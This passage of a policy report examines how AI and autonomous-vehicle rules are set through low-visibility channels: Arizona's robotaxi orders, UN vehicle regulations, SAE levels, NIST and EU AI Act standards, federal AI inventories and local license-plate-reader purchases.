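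The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor safety practices and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight. It recommended that the state make companies apply for permission to test and submit a plan for managing the risks. A basic application form might well have included a question about what the car would do if the operator stopped paying attention.

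Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Arizona program that May. But an order he had signed on March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before Herzberg's death, stayed in force. It let companies operate with nobody in the car if they certified that they met certain conditions, and the legislature wrote similar terms into law in 2021. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

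Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020 under the same permissive rules. Debate has since shifted to autonomous trucks, which face public wariness and lawsuits as states write rules for them (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

### The UN vehicle forum

Most other car-making countries use vehicle rules that governments negotiate in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Members of its 1958 agreement, including the EU, Britain and Japan, recognize each other's approvals. A government-appointed authority tests a model before sale, whereas manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles.

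Specialist working groups draft the rules. Governments vote on them, and carmakers' associations and other organizations attend and contribute. A new rule needs the support of four-fifths of the members voting, and takes effect about six months later unless more than a fifth of the members object, so silence counts as consent. National parliaments rarely vote on individual rules. The drafts are on a public website, but following them takes time and technical knowledge, which again favors organizations that can send someone to every meeting.

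The forum adopted its first binding rule for automated driving, Regulation 157, in 2020. It covered cars that keep to their lane in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, with a person ready to take over. Members later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Few cars on sale have used the rule. The forum aimed to adopt a broader package for vehicles that drive without human supervision in June 2026. Its drafters chose to require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and monitoring after sale, as well as track and road tests.

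The United States belongs only to a parallel agreement from 1998. A government that votes for a rule under this agreement promises to put it through its own rulemaking process but doesn't have to adopt it. A decision in Geneva would therefore lead to notice and comment at NHTSA, while in Europe the Geneva vote itself settles most of the content.

### Crash records

The best safety evidence comes from Waymo, whose researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study is the company's own, and its result depends on how Waymo estimated crash rates for human drivers, whose crashes often go unreported. But the researchers published their method, and the gap is too large for reasonable changes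 in the estimates to remove.

Deaths are harder to assess. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver. At the US average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over that distance. Counts this small can't show whether Waymo's fatality rate is much better or somewhat worse than that of human drivers. Companies with fewer miles have even less data, and their fatality rates can't be calculated from federal crash reports without mileage.

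These figures don't clearly show that quiet approvals produced worse decisions. Regulators approved both Cruise and Waymo at the most heavily attended hearing, and Cruise failed within three months. Staff approved Waymo's expansion without a vote, and Waymo's crash record since then has been good. Arizona's order allowed both Uber's dangerous tests and Waymo's much safer service. How carefully a company worked and whether regulators could stop it quickly mattered more to safety than how many people attended the hearing, though there are too few approvals to separate these influences well.

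Arizona's approach is harder to defend than California's. Arizona skipped both the debate and the technical review, and the NTSB found that the missing review contributed to the crash. California's staff also acted without a debate, but they checked a safety plan against published rules, and the DMV could suspend a permit.

Crash figures also leave out much of what people objected to, such as a fire engine stuck behind a stalled robotaxi or a taxi driver's lost income. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, even though nobody had been hurt. An open process can bring in such concerns, as in Washington, D.C., where the council held a ten-hour hearing in July 2026 with testimony from more than 80 people and organizations. The revised bill, published in November, would cap each fleet at 200 vehicles, set a deadline for wheelchair access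 and let rideshare drivers organize (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

If Waymo's figures are roughly right, a city that spends an extra year debating driverless cars will have some injuries that the cars would have prevented. The number would be small for a fleet of 200 and much larger if the cars replaced a substantial share of the city's driving.

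## Technical standards bodies

In March 2018, Arizona's governor issued an order opening the state's roads to cars with no one inside. The order took its definition of a fully autonomous vehicle from J3016, a voluntary standard written by a committee of engineers at SAE International, a professional association. J3016 had no legal force of its own. Such a standard gains legal force when a legislature or regulator refers to it in a binding rule, when a statute gives firms a defense for following it, or when a buyer requires it in a contract.

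### The SAE driving levels

J3016, which SAE first published in 2014, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Helps with either steering or speed | Drive |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
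| 4 | Drives in limited conditions | Nothing within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

NHTSA's 2016 guidance adopted SAE International's levels of driving automation in place of its own. California's DMV requires a testing permit only for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, so the line between Levels 2 and 3 determines who needs the state's permission to test.

That line depends on the role the manufacturer designed the system to play, so two cars with similar abilities can fall on opposite sides of it. Tesla describes the driver-assistance software it sells to car owners as Level 2. In 2016, Uber refused to apply for a California permit, similarly arguing that its test cars still needed a person to monitor them. The DMV rejected the argument.

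SAE's committee wrote its levels of driving automation to describe systems, not to rank their safety. A Level 2 car whose driver has stopped watching the road may be more dangerous than a Level 4 taxi, but only the taxi's maker needs an autonomous-vehicle permit. Regulators, rather than the committee, created this difference by using the definitions to decide which vehicles to supervise.

### The US risk management framework in state laws

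NIST, the federal measurement agency that tests face recognition software, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST took comments on two drafts. The framework divides risk management into four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", for example, a company would test how often its software makes mistakes and whom they harm. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate.

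Some states have given companies a legal reason to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves and also followed the latest version of the framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable, but the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. Since January 2026, a company in Texas can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's companion document on generative AI or with another recognized framework. Montana requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk policy that takes the NIST framework into account.

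The phrase "most recent version" gives NIST some influence over state law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST made such changes to the generative AI document, a company could meet the Texas standard without considering those subjects, and no Texas legislator would have voted on the change. A state can avoid this by naming a specific edition, but then it must amend the law whenever that edition goes out of date.

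Buyers can make a standard binding without legislation. If a city writes the standard into a request for proposals and then into the contract, a supplier that ignores it is in breach. A 1995 law also requires federal agencies to use voluntary standards from private bodies instead of writing their own specifications, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

### The EU's route from request to legal presumption

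The European Union gives standards more force than Texas does. A product that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. EU legislators have relied on this method since 1985, when they began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies.

The AI Act sets short requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These systems must, for example, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act leaves others to work out what that means for a given product.

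The process began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked two private organizations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write the standards. The Commission replaced that request in June 2025 to match the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request, but they accepted the first one.

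A joint committee, JTC 21, which the two organizations set up in 2021, then drafts the text in working groups. National standards bodies appoint most of its experts. Seven Commission officials are observers. They explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or write the text.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. They then vote formally on the final version, each on behalf of its country and after consulting its own committee of experts.

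The Commission then assesses whether the standard covers the legal requirements it is meant to. In a trial run in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against a checklist. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the drafts and how the standards fitted together, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. If the Commission is satisfied with a final text, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the presumption begins. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

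By early December 2026 one AI Act standard, EN 18286, had completed this process. It sets out how a company should manage the quality of its high-risk AI systems, including the documents it keeps and the controls it applies over a system's life. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the closing date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the later dates.

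| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | From 2023 to autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, with comments from anyone | From late 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed June 11, 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | July 12, 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | October 14, 2026 |
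| Presumption of conformity | Applies to companies that follow the standard | Covers the Act's article on quality management |

Before the committee finished this standard, the Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 instead, but found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed from the Act's. Colorado's legislators, however, had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as grounds for a defense.

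### How much risk is acceptable?

The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but does not define the word. That left JTC 21 to decide whether to define it. Its draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for public enquiry in 2026. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

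Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants, and each product assesses 50,000 qualified people a year. One company decides it can accept wrongly rejecting 1% of them, or 500 people, while the other accepts 4%, or 2,000 people. Both could follow the draft if they set their limits through the process it prescribes and keep the evidence. Parliament left the choice of limit to the committee, which has so far left it to the companies, and applicants have had no say at any stage.

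The committee had a good reason not to choose one number. Software that looks for tumors needs different limits from software that grades exams, and a single figure would be wrong for nearly every product. The committee could instead set limits for particular uses, but its experts would then have to agree on how many wrongful rejections an employer may cause, which is not a technical question. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* made this point about the whole project, noting that the standards bodies would face "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights.

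The draft includes an annex on setting limits for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so companies need not follow it. The Commission will have to decide whether that is enough. Under its checklist, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and contain tests that other people can reproduce.

### Who sits on JTC 21

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, published a report on the committee's members called *Bias baked in*. It identified 143 people and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, while 9% came from civil society groups. The committee does not publish its members' employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory had to identify them itself.

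The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman relied on a different count, taken from a questionnaire that a task group inside JTC 21 sent to members in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

Both counts could be accurate, because they classify consultants differently. The Observatory's 55% comes to about 79 people. If 15 of them were consultants who described themselves as independent, counting them separately would lower the business share to about 45%. A consultant may have no client with an interest in the standard, or may be working for one of the companies it will regulate, so the Observatory wants consultants to declare their clients.

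Neither count measures influence, since a member who drafts clauses every week has more effect than one who only reads the minutes. The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because its engineers know how the systems work and its companies will have to use the standards. That is a fair reason to include industry, but it is less persuasive on questions such as how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may reject.

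Civil society holds some important positions. EU law recognizes four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work, and all four follow JTC 21. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group and helped draft EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The environmental group mostly monitors the committee's work.

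### Time, fees, delegations and confidentiality

The main obstacle for other groups is time. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 documents that JTC 21 has published and 35 more in development. Each takes years of meetings. A large company can assign an engineer to each one that affects its products, but a charity with one policy officer has to choose which ones to follow.

The EU pays the four recognized organizations to take part. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental group €833,000, ETUC €366,000 and the small-business group €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standards work, including toys and construction products as well as AI. A Commission evaluation found that the funding mostly offsets their costs, but that the groups still struggle with the length of the process and a shortage of people who understand it.

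A charity outside these four usually has to join through its national standards body. Some national bodies charge for a seat on a committee, and the published standards also cost money. To influence the European text, the charity must first persuade its national delegation, which may consist largely of companies. It then needs support from other countries' delegations. The four recognized groups told the Commission that uneven participation at national level reduces their influence in Europe.

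Confidentiality makes it harder for committee members to ask outsiders for help. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct also forbids members from revealing the identity or employer of someone who spoke in a meeting without consent. An expert who thinks a clause is dangerous therefore cannot show it to a journalist or name the company that proposed it. These rules protect frank discussion between competitors, but they also make it difficult for the public to learn of a dispute before the committee has settled it.

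JTC 21 has tried to be more open than most standards committees. It runs a public website, and its task group produces ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which explains the state of each draft. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

Public enquiry is the only stage where outsiders can read a full draft and comment on it. Some national bodies, including Britain's and Germany's, let people read drafts online for free while the enquiry is open. But outsiders have only a few months to understand a text that experts have spent years agreeing on, and to argue for changes.

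### Two court rulings

The EU's highest court has ruled twice on whether harmonized standards are part of the law. In the first case, James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had bought crushed rock from a supplier, Irish Asphalt, for a youth center in Dublin, and cracks appeared in the finished building. The builder said the rock did not meet a harmonized standard for construction materials. Ireland's supreme court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

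In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though no public institution had drafted it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published a reference to it, and publication had legal effects. The court added that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

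Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four standards on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards are part of EU law, the rule of law requires free access to that law, and people need to be able to check what it requires of them.

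The ruling threatens standards bodies' funding, because they sell copies of their standards. It did not abolish their copyright or require them to put every standard online. A resident can ask the Commission for a harmonized standard and should get it.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no comparable right to the earlier drafts, minutes and experts' contributions. It also says it must refuse requests for those papers because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Under this reading, the public gained a right to read EN 18286 for free in October 2026, after the enquiry and the vote, when it was too late to change the text.

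Corporate Europe Observatory tried to use the two rulings to open up the earlier stages. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in late August that it did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained to the Ombudsman in July, seeking published affiliations and minutes, a register of consultants' clients and a better balance of interests, similar to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

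In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said that those rules would not work for standards, because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude any company that makes AI systems. This is a good argument against copying the rules whole, but not against letting members keep their seats and declare their employers. On that point the Commission said only that someone would need to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that the two are private organizations with their own rules.

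The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had properly reviewed their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.

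### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission first wanted the AI standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed that deadline. The June 2025 request set a new deadline of August 31, 2025, less than ten weeks later, which they also missed.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the national bodies could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard.

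Skipping the final vote is the hardest of these measures to defend. Suppose a patients' group pointed out during the enquiry that a testing clause did not require companies to check results for older people. The committee could agree and still publish the clause unchanged. Companies that followed it would get the legal presumption of conformity, and the correction would have to wait for a new edition. National bodies would also lose their chance to reject the final text. The small drafting group left no room for newcomers.

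CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that companies urgently needed the standards. EN 18286 eventually went to a formal vote. The boards had aimed to have the whole set ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The European Union then postponed the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and the member states adopted in July, took effect six days before that date. It gives systems for uses such as hiring and law enforcement until December 2, 2027, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices until August 2, 2028. The legislators also cited member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

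Unlike the standards, the postponement went through a public legislative process, but legislators had few good options by then. They could have let the duties apply on time, but companies would have had to work out for themselves what an "appropriate" level of accuracy was, at greater cost and with more disputes. The committee had no power to delay the Act, but its late work had that effect, whether or not anyone slowed it on purpose. A person whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the 2024 law promised.

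According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonized standard for the Act. Others were in development, including the draft on risk management and a CEN-CENELEC draft on cybersecurity, which went out for comment in mid-2026. A company can therefore get a presumption that its quality management is adequate, but not that its product is accurate, secure or safe. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was relying on the code of practice. The current request for high-risk systems expires on February 28, 2027.

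### The case for leaving it to standards bodies

Legislators cannot write a test for the robustness of an image classifier, and they would struggle to update one every two years. The engineers who can write one mostly work for companies or advise them. A committee that excluded these engineers would probably produce standards that companies could not follow, and companies would then have to prove compliance in more expensive ways.

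Standards bodies also work by consensus, so a text should not go forward while an important group has sustained objections to it. This gives a determined minority, such as a consumer group, more power than a majority vote would. Consensus is slow, which partly explains the missed deadlines. It may also encourage committees to avoid the hardest questions, since experts who disagree about acceptable risk can still agree to let each company decide.

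Exporters care most about international compatibility, because a manufacturer that can test a product once and sell it in forty countries saves money, and so do its customers. World trade rules push governments toward international standards for this reason. The Commission's request allows JTC 21 to build on these standards, but only where they fit the Act's purpose and EU values. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that this condition can exclude a standard that companies already use.

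The main alternative is for the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. It usually publishes drafts of such measures for four weeks of comment, and anyone can read the final text for free, so outsiders would see more than they do now. But they could no longer take part in the drafting, and the technical quality might suffer. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this for the AI Act unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

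The Commission has since proposed making this fallback easier to use. In October 2026 it published a reform of the standards system that would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications can replace a late standard and let other organizations contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The reform aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, which is still longer than the time between the Commission's first AI request and the date when the high-risk duties were supposed to begin.

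## How much AI policy passes through these channels

Any estimate of how much AI policy passes through channels that get little public attention depends on whether one counts legal instruments, systems in use or people affected. A count of the EU's AI laws, for example, would include the July 2026 regulation that postponed the duties for high-risk systems but omit the draft standard that lets each company decide how many qualified job applicants its software may wrongly reject.

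Medicare's AI reviews rank very differently on the three measures. They began with one notice in the Federal Register and use software from six companies, but they may affect up to 6.4 million patients. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), federal agencies reported 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but most probably matter little to anyone outside the office.

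### Laws and regulations

Legislatures look busy when AI policy is measured by the number of legal instruments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 150 state AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. For the same year, Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports a count of 159 from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives 144, out of 1,208 bills, and the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* gives about 100 measures in 38 states.

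The totals differ partly because the groups define an AI law differently. Stanford HAI counts a state law only if its final text contains the words "artificial intelligence", which would exclude a law that refers only to "automated decisions". The New York University center counts laws on data centers separately.

By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. California had not passed any by then but has since enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas of people, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

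Congress passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. The same report lists 58 federal AI regulations for 2025, of which the Executive Office of the President issued 28, or 48%. All the examples it gives from that office are executive orders, which a president can sign without notice and comment, so about half of the year's "regulations" probably had no comment period. Many executive orders make the news, though, so they lack public deliberation more than public attention.

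Calculating the share of AI policy that passes through low-salience channels from these totals would require a matching count of AI guidance, standards and purchasing rules. Only rough counts exist even for federal guidance as a whole. Stanford HAI also warns that volume does not measure significance, because one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. Counts of less visible instruments would have the same limitation, since the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 computing operations, which decides which models count as general-purpose, would be a single entry.

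### Federal uses of AI

The best data on systems in use come from the inventories that federal agencies must publish. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies labeled 445 of these (12.3%) as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445. About half of the 3,611 uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026).

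Government Executive estimates that reported AI uses have grown 105% since 2024, while Brookings estimates 69%. The estimates differ because Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 and Brookings, judging by its percentages, from about 2,130. Brookings fellow Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA," which reported 425 uses, more than any agency except the health department.

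The inventories are least complete for some of the most sensitive work. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. The Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because the law limits what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

The number of high-impact uses also depends on each agency's judgment. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had moved 32 out of the high-impact category, which requires extra safeguards, and eight into it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses. For more than half of the 32, the agency reasoned that the software's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation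 lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

Agencies can normally adopt a tool without a vote in Congress or a comment period, so nearly all of the 3,611 uses probably began as internal decisions or purchases. This is an inference from the procedure, because the inventories do not record whether anyone debated a use beforehand.

### How much government AI comes from vendors

Brookings found that contractors helped build about 63% of the federal AI uses for which agencies said who had developed them, and 72% of those in full operation. But agencies gave this information for only about 1,600 of the 3,611 uses listed. Contractors' share of all the listed uses could be anywhere from about 28%, if agencies built all the others themselves, to 84%, if contractors worked on all of them.

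Other evidence suggests the figure is in the upper half of that range. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that more than half of federal agencies' AI tools came from commercial vendors, as Johnson and colleagues note. Scholars expect a higher share in state and local governments, which have fewer people able to build AI.

Many of the purchases are small. Stanford HAI found 3,347 federal AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, with a median value of about $150,000. Marshalltown, Iowa, agreed to pay more than that each year for plate readers and cameras.

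However, the share of AI that governments buy doesn't measure how much they adopt with little public debate. Berkeley debated its police purchases in public for years, and an agency that writes its own software may not have to hold any public meetings.

### A calculation for license plate readers

No inventory like the federal one covers all US cities, but a rough calculation is possible for Flock Safety's cameras and software. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties have dropped the company since 2021, but that Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products. The ACLU of Georgia and the ACLU of Wisconsin both count 26 jurisdictions with the kind of surveillance ordinance the ACLU promotes.

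About one Flock community in 200 (26 of 5,000, or 0.5%) has a local law that guarantees a public review before police acquire surveillance technology. The true share is probably lower, because Flock has more than 5,000 customers and some of the 26 places may not be among them. The ACLU's count may miss a recent ordinance or two, but even 40 ordinances would bring the share only to 0.8%. Lawfare counted 14 such laws in 2020, so cities have been adopting them slowly.

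The share also depends on the denominator. *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (Crump, 2021) puts the number of US law enforcement agencies at about 18,000. The ACLU says the 26 ordinances cover nearly 18 million people, in a country of roughly 340 million.

| Counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 26 places with an ordinance | 5,000 communities using Flock | 0.5% |
| 26 places with an ordinance | 18,000 law enforcement agencies | 0.1% |
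| 18 million people covered | 340 million US residents | 5% |

The share of people covered is much higher because several large cities have ordinances. Almost all of the ordinances require an elected body to approve new surveillance technology, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. But New York City's 2020 law requires only that the police write impact and use policies, not that the council vote. If the 18 million people the ACLU counts include New York's roughly 8.5 million residents, fewer than 3% of Americans live where such an ordinance guarantees a vote.

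All these percentages measure only guaranteed review. Many places without an ordinance have still held an open vote. Flower Mound, Brentwood, Marshalltown and Palm Springs all discussed Flock contracts at council meetings, apparently without an ordinance requiring it. State law or a city's spending limits may also require a vote. The 0.5% therefore does not show how many of the other 4,974 communities debated their cameras, and that number could be in the thousands.

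### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most known cases of quiet decisions came to light because something went wrong or someone objected. Protests drew attention to Oakland's two-minute review of its surveillance center, and a lawsuit drew attention to Seattle's drone. Law reviews are unlikely to cover a two-minute council review of software that then worked well.

Reporters are more likely to uncover quiet decisions that turn out badly, which makes quiet decisions look both rarer and more harmful than they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that councils approve 1,000 AI contracts without discussion and 50 turn out badly. Reporters uncover half of the bad ones (25) and 1% of the rest (about 10). Anyone studying only these 35 known cases would conclude that about 70% of quiet approvals end badly, when the true rate is 5%, and would miss more than 96% of the approvals.

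The known cases are also biased toward cities with active residents, a local newspaper and good public records. Oakland has all three, while a small town where the police use the same software may have none.

A few sources are less exposed to this problem. The leaked Clearview records covered searches whether or not they had caused trouble, and Michigan's review of its fraud findings included ones that claimants had not appealed. The federal inventories, though incomplete, also include uses that nobody has complained about. These sources deserve more weight than a larger number of scandals, but none covers consent agendas.

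### What a study of council votes would need

A study of consent agendas would have to estimate the share of AI purchases that councils approve without discussion. To avoid the bias in the known cases, researchers would choose cities at random within population bands and add all 26 places with surveillance ordinances for comparison.

Researchers would also need to start from purchases rather than agendas, because searching agendas for "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition" would miss items like Savannah's "Agency Management Software". They could take a list of AI vendors, find payments to them in each city's spending records and trace each payment back to a council vote. Some payments would lead to no vote, because the purchase fell below the cost threshold for a vote or another agency supplied the tool. Researchers should report these cases separately, since the council had no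 chance to discuss them.

For each vote, they would use the agenda, minutes and recording to note:

- whether staff had put the item on the consent agenda, and whether anyone pulled it
- how many minutes the council spent on it, and how many residents spoke
- whether the agenda entry said what the software does
- the price, and whether a grant paid for it.

Two people would independently code the same sample of votes to check whether they agreed on what counts as AI and as discussion. A language model could search the transcripts first, if people checked a random selection of its results, including votes it had rejected.

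The study could be moderate in size. Estimating a percentage to within five points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about 385 independent votes. Votes in one city are not independent, because the same clerk usually prepares every agenda. If each city supplied four votes and those votes were moderately alike (a correlation of 0.3), the study would need 1.9 times as many, or about 730 votes from 183 cities. Most of the work would be tracing the payments.

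The result would still measure discussion, not its quality. A study that looked only at agenda type would have recorded the Oakland committee's 2010 vote as open, although no member asked a question.

### Which channels have the best evidence

The evidence that AI policy passes through a channel is strongest for procurement and weakest for consent agendas.

| Channel, from strongest evidence to weakest | Best evidence | Main gap |
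|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Federal inventories, interviews in seven cities, leaked Clearview records | No count of free tools and purchases below cost thresholds |
| Agency guidance | Published documents with clear effects, such as the White House memoranda and the EU threshold | No count of AI guidance; the best research on how firms respond is older than most of it |
| Technical standards | Laws and permit rules that rely on named standards | Only one harmonized standard for the AI Act so far, and most duties for high-risk systems have not begun |
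| Consent agendas | A handful of cases from local news, minutes and law reviews | No estimate of how often councils approve AI without discussion |

This ranking reflects how much researchers know about each channel, so consent agendas might matter more than their rank suggests. Standards for the AI Act could also become more important than guidance once the Act's high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

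On this evidence, most government deployments of AI in the United States probably pass through channels that get little public attention. The federal figures are the strongest support for this. The conclusion for cities rests mainly on interviews and on how purchasing rules work. There are no comparable figures here on systems in use in the EU.

The claim that most of the important rules pass this way is much weaker. Legislatures enacted the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws that make developers of the most advanced models assess and report serious risks. According to Brennen, Democratic-led and Republican-led states together enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. These laws set out what companies owe the public, and legislators voted on them openly.

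But legislators often let someone else decide what a duty requires, as the European Parliament did for accuracy and Texas did by relying on a NIST document. Other important rules never went through a legislature, including the White House memoranda that set the safeguards for all 445 high-impact federal uses of AI.

Governments' own use of AI was the most common theme among state AI bills in 2025, with 223 bills, according to preliminary data in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for states' purchases of AI for their own use, so legislatures still have room to bring those purchases into public view.

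## Whether public debate changes decisions

License plate readers are the best available test of whether public attention changes decisions that officials made quietly. Thousands of US communities bought much the same product from one company, Flock Safety, often with little discussion. In 2025 and 2026 the cameras became a national controversy, and hundreds of local governments reconsidered their existing contracts. But public attention doesn't necessarily lead to deliberation, since a sheriff can cancel a contract after a week of bad press without anyone holding a hearing.

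### What raised attention

Flock, a license plate surveillance company, lets police search images from other agencies' cameras across the country. *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, says this network has helped federal agents find people to deport, and that police used it to try to track a Texas woman who had had an abortion. In January 2026, the council in Santa Cruz, California, voted 6–1 to end its Flock contract after reports that outside agencies had searched local data for federal immigration officers (Santa Cruz Local, 2026).

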